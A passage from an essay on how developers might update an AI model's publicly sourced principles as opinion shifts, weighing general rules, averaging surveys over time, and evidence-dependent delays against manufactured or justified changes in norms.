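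Developers can also rely less on current opinion by choosing more general rules. The public's principles in *Collective Constitutional AI* included giving balanced information, and that rule doesn't need updating when support for assisted dying moves from, say, 45% to 55%. Someone still has to decide which questions should get a balanced answer, and that can change as quickly as opinion on the questions themselves. For example, few people today would want a balanced answer about whether slavery was wrong.

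The most disputed remedy is to average opinion over time. Suppose a developer surveys people every three months and uses the average of the last twelve surveys. Support for a view has been steady at 40%, then jumps to 64%. If it drops back after one survey, the average never rises above 42%. If the increase lasts, the average passes 50% at the sixth survey at the new level and reaches 64% only at the twelfth, almost three years after the jump.

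That delay gives people time to reconsider and to discover fake accounts or a misleading campaign. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues also supports slow updating. But waiting favours the older norm, and the people whom that norm burdens have to bear it for longer. If the change was justified, the system would still reflect the old view more than a year after most people had abandoned it. Averaging would equally slow a justified return to an earlier norm. It also can't filter out a manufactured change that has passed its tipping point and now sustains itself.

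A developer could make the delay depend on the evidence. Waiting three years would gain little if anonymous answers have changed as well as open ones, panel members can give their reasons, and a deliberating sample reaches the same view. The case for waiting is much stronger if only public expression has changed.
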